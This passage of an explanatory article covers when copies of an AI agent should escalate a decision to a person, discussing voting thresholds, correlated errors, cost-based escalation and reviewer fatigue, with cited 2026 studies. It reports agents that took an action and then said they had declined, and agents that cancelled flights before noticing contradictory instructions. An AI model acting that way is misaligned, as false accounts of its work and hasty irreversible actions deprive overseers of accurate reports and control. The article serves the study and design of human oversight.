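If the reviewer is right 97% of the time and a mistake costs 500, the threshold drops from 96% to 93%. The copies are right 94% of the time, so the engineer should now act on their verdict.

### Why the error rate must come from past outcomes

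Copies can agree on a mistake, so the chance of error can't be inferred directly from the share of dissenting votes, which is 12.5% in a seven-to-one split and zero in a unanimous vote.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three different models answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened. Unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time and two-to-one majorities 57.8%, both below the vote shares of 100% and 67%. Unanimous answers with above-median stated confidence were right 97.9% of the time, and the other unanimous answers 75.4%. Among split votes, confidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

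With a review cost of 20 and an error cost of 500, a system should act alone only when the chance of error is below 4%. Only the confident, unanimous answers, 47% of the total, meet that standard. These rates come from Kota's models and questions, so the shop needs to measure its own.

A small record gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Six mistakes in 100 past decisions give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true rate. That range includes both break-even rates, 4% for the costlier mistake and 10% for the cheaper one. The record can also be biased if the shop only learns the outcome of decisions that someone reviewed, so the shop should check the outcomes of a random sample of the decisions that the system made alone.

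With more past cases, a program can estimate the chance of error from several signals at once. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained such a program for content moderation, using token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and its reports that it lacked evidence or that the policy was unclear. They then chose the escalation threshold that minimised cost on separate cases. Their cost formula rewards each caught error and also penalises each missed one, which in effect doubles the cost of an error. An operator who uses the method should instead add up only the actual losses and review costs.

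Such signals can catch some unanimous mistakes. The method in *From Debate to Decision* (2026) takes the probabilities that agents give each option after a debate and uses past cases to determine which options it can safely rule out. If more than one option remains, it escalates to a person. At one setting, it flagged 81.9% of 586 cases in which all the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. Simple cutoffs tuned on past cases flagged about 80%, so an operator may not need the full method. Either approach is useful only if it doesn't also escalate most of the right answers.

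### Majority, unanimity and veto

When copies vote to approve or reject an action, the operator has to choose how many must approve it, from one copy to all of them. Requiring all of them to approve is the same as giving every copy a veto, unless copies can abstain, because an abstention blocks unanimous approval but doesn't count as a veto.

Suppose each of five copies approves 20% of bad actions. If their votes are independent, all five approve a bad action about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Now suppose the copies share a blind spot that makes them all approve the same 10% of bad actions, and each independently approves one in nine of the rest. Each copy still approves 20% of bad actions overall, but all five now approve about 10% of them.

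| Approvals required | Bad actions approved, independent votes | Bad actions approved, shared blind spot | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Three (majority) | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.7% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Five (unanimity, or a single veto) | 0.03% | 10.0% | 41% |

The last column assumes that the copies vote independently on good actions. With the blind spot, requiring unanimity instead of a majority prevents only one more false approval per hundred bad actions, and refuses forty more of every hundred good ones.

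The best threshold depends on the costs as well:

expected loss = (share bad × false approval rate × its cost) + (share good × false refusal rate × its cost)

Suppose 10% of proposed actions are bad, each false approval causes a loss of 500, and each false refusal causes a loss of 20. If votes are independent, the total loss per thousand actions is about 1,800 when four approvals are required and about 3,050 under majority rule. With the blind spot, majority rule does better, with a loss of about 5,670 compared with 6,500 for four approvals. An operator who wrongly assumed independence would choose a stricter rule than the evidence supports.

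### When copies err together more on bad actions

In this example, the copies' votes are correlated only on bad actions. Statisticians call this state-dependent correlation, and it can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. A good action gets all five approvals 59% of the time and a bad one 10%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. A good action gets exactly four approvals 33% of the time and a bad one 0.06%, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The second ratio is higher because the blind spot always produces five approvals, so a single refusal rules it out.

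Real blind spots are rarely so complete. But Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found the same reversal in a less extreme mathematical model, where nine approvals out of nine could be weaker evidence than eight. However, Kota's unanimous answers were much more reliable than the split ones, so an operator should check past cases for the reversal before acting on it.

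Li and Hai also measured correlations in 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, short programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each vote depends on a hidden score, and estimated how strongly the scores were correlated. For repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority vote of three runs barely reduced the loss. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

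They then chose voting thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half:

| How the threshold was set | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from taking the costs into account, which is also the easier step. Most of these committees combined different models, and the models gave one-word verdicts without extended reasoning. Copies that spend an hour investigating a repository may differ from one another more than the repeated runs did. Still, the results give little reason to expect five quick approvals from one model to be much safer than a single approval.

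### Whether agents stop when they should

An operator could let the agent decide when to escalate, but models differ widely in when they do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions, told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the rule was about 53% accurate, and GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was about 91% accurate. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

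Telling the model how bad each outcome was helped, especially when it could also reason at length. When researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and gave it more reasoning, it chose the option with the lower expected penalty 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Comparing expected penalties is simple arithmetic, so it is safer to have ordinary software do it using measured error rates.

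Agents also miss clear reasons to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version where the agent should act and another where a single change, such as two records that contradict each other, means it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop.

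Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28% of pairs correct, which is a poor sign for an agent that must settle conflicts. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then said it had declined. Several models, for example, cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

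The best models of late 2026 are newer than those tested here and may do better, but progress on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee that they will. Across generations, the Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. The agents were no more cautious when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

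Permission to delete the column should therefore come from outside the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pattern now common on agent platforms, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person's explicit, recorded decision. For the migration, the software could withhold the database password until a person approves the deletion.

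### What a reviewer needs to see

A person asked to decide may read only the first of eight long reviews, or may not know what a raw command does. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reported problems with agents and files involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect. The request should state that the script will delete the old address column and whether the shop can recover it.

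The reviewer also needs to know where the copies diverged, and software can help find that point. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran a question-answering agent at Adobe ten times on each of 739 questions and aligned the steps of each pair of runs whose answers differed. In 43.9% of these 8,092 pairs, the runs first differed in how they searched for documents. Often the only difference at that point was the number of searches in the opening round, and a reviewer wouldn't learn much from that.

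A better choice is the first difference that could affect the verdict. *SWE-Trail* (2026), which describes a way to collect runs for training coding agents, includes useful instructions for finding such differences. A model compares a successful run with a failed one on the same problem. It is told to ignore changes in wording and harmless changes in order, and to look for a new hypothesis, a different part of the code, a different edit or test, or a different decision about when to stop. In the migration, the important difference is that one copy searched the yearly jobs and the others stopped at the nightly ones.

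The engineer could send the finance manager a request like this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | Delete the old address column tonight; only last night's backup could restore it |
| Rival conclusions | Ship now, or wait until someone changes the tax report |
| First important difference | One copy searched the yearly jobs; seven searched only the nightly ones |
| Evidence | The line of the tax report that reads the column, and its last run date |
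| Minority's case | The report will fail in January, when the company needs it to file its taxes |
| Open question | Does anyone still use this report? |

The minority's case should appear in full even though only one copy made it, because a summary of the majority view would leave out the fact that the manager can check. Each claim should link to its source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an assistant that cited its evidence than with no help, so the citations may not explain the whole gain.

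The request also has to go to the right person. Bachar and colleagues send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and cases that the rules don't cover to the people who write the rules. The finance manager can say whether anyone uses the tax report, but not how much downtime the shop should accept.

### Review fatigue and delay

Each request for review uses some of the reviewer's attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Escalating every doubtful case can therefore make reviews of the important cases worse.

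*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue with 125 proposed actions and a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional one. Sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the 64% isn't a target, but they illustrate why a decision to ask for review should take into account its effect on later reviews.

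*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, rotating people between tasks, and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. The shop could also use the planted errors to measure the catch rate that the cost rule requires. Shahid and colleagues propose recording what a reviewer changed and why. This would add to the record of past outcomes, though they warn that reviewers can be wrong too.

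Waiting also causes losses. Kota notes that in UMA, a system for settling prediction markets, disputes that go to a human vote take 48 to 96 hours. If delaying the migration by a day adds a loss of 15, the total loss from a review rises to 35, and an expected loss of 30 no longer justifies one. If the engineer asks and nobody replies, the script should stay off, because the shop can still run it tomorrow but may not be able to recover a deleted column.
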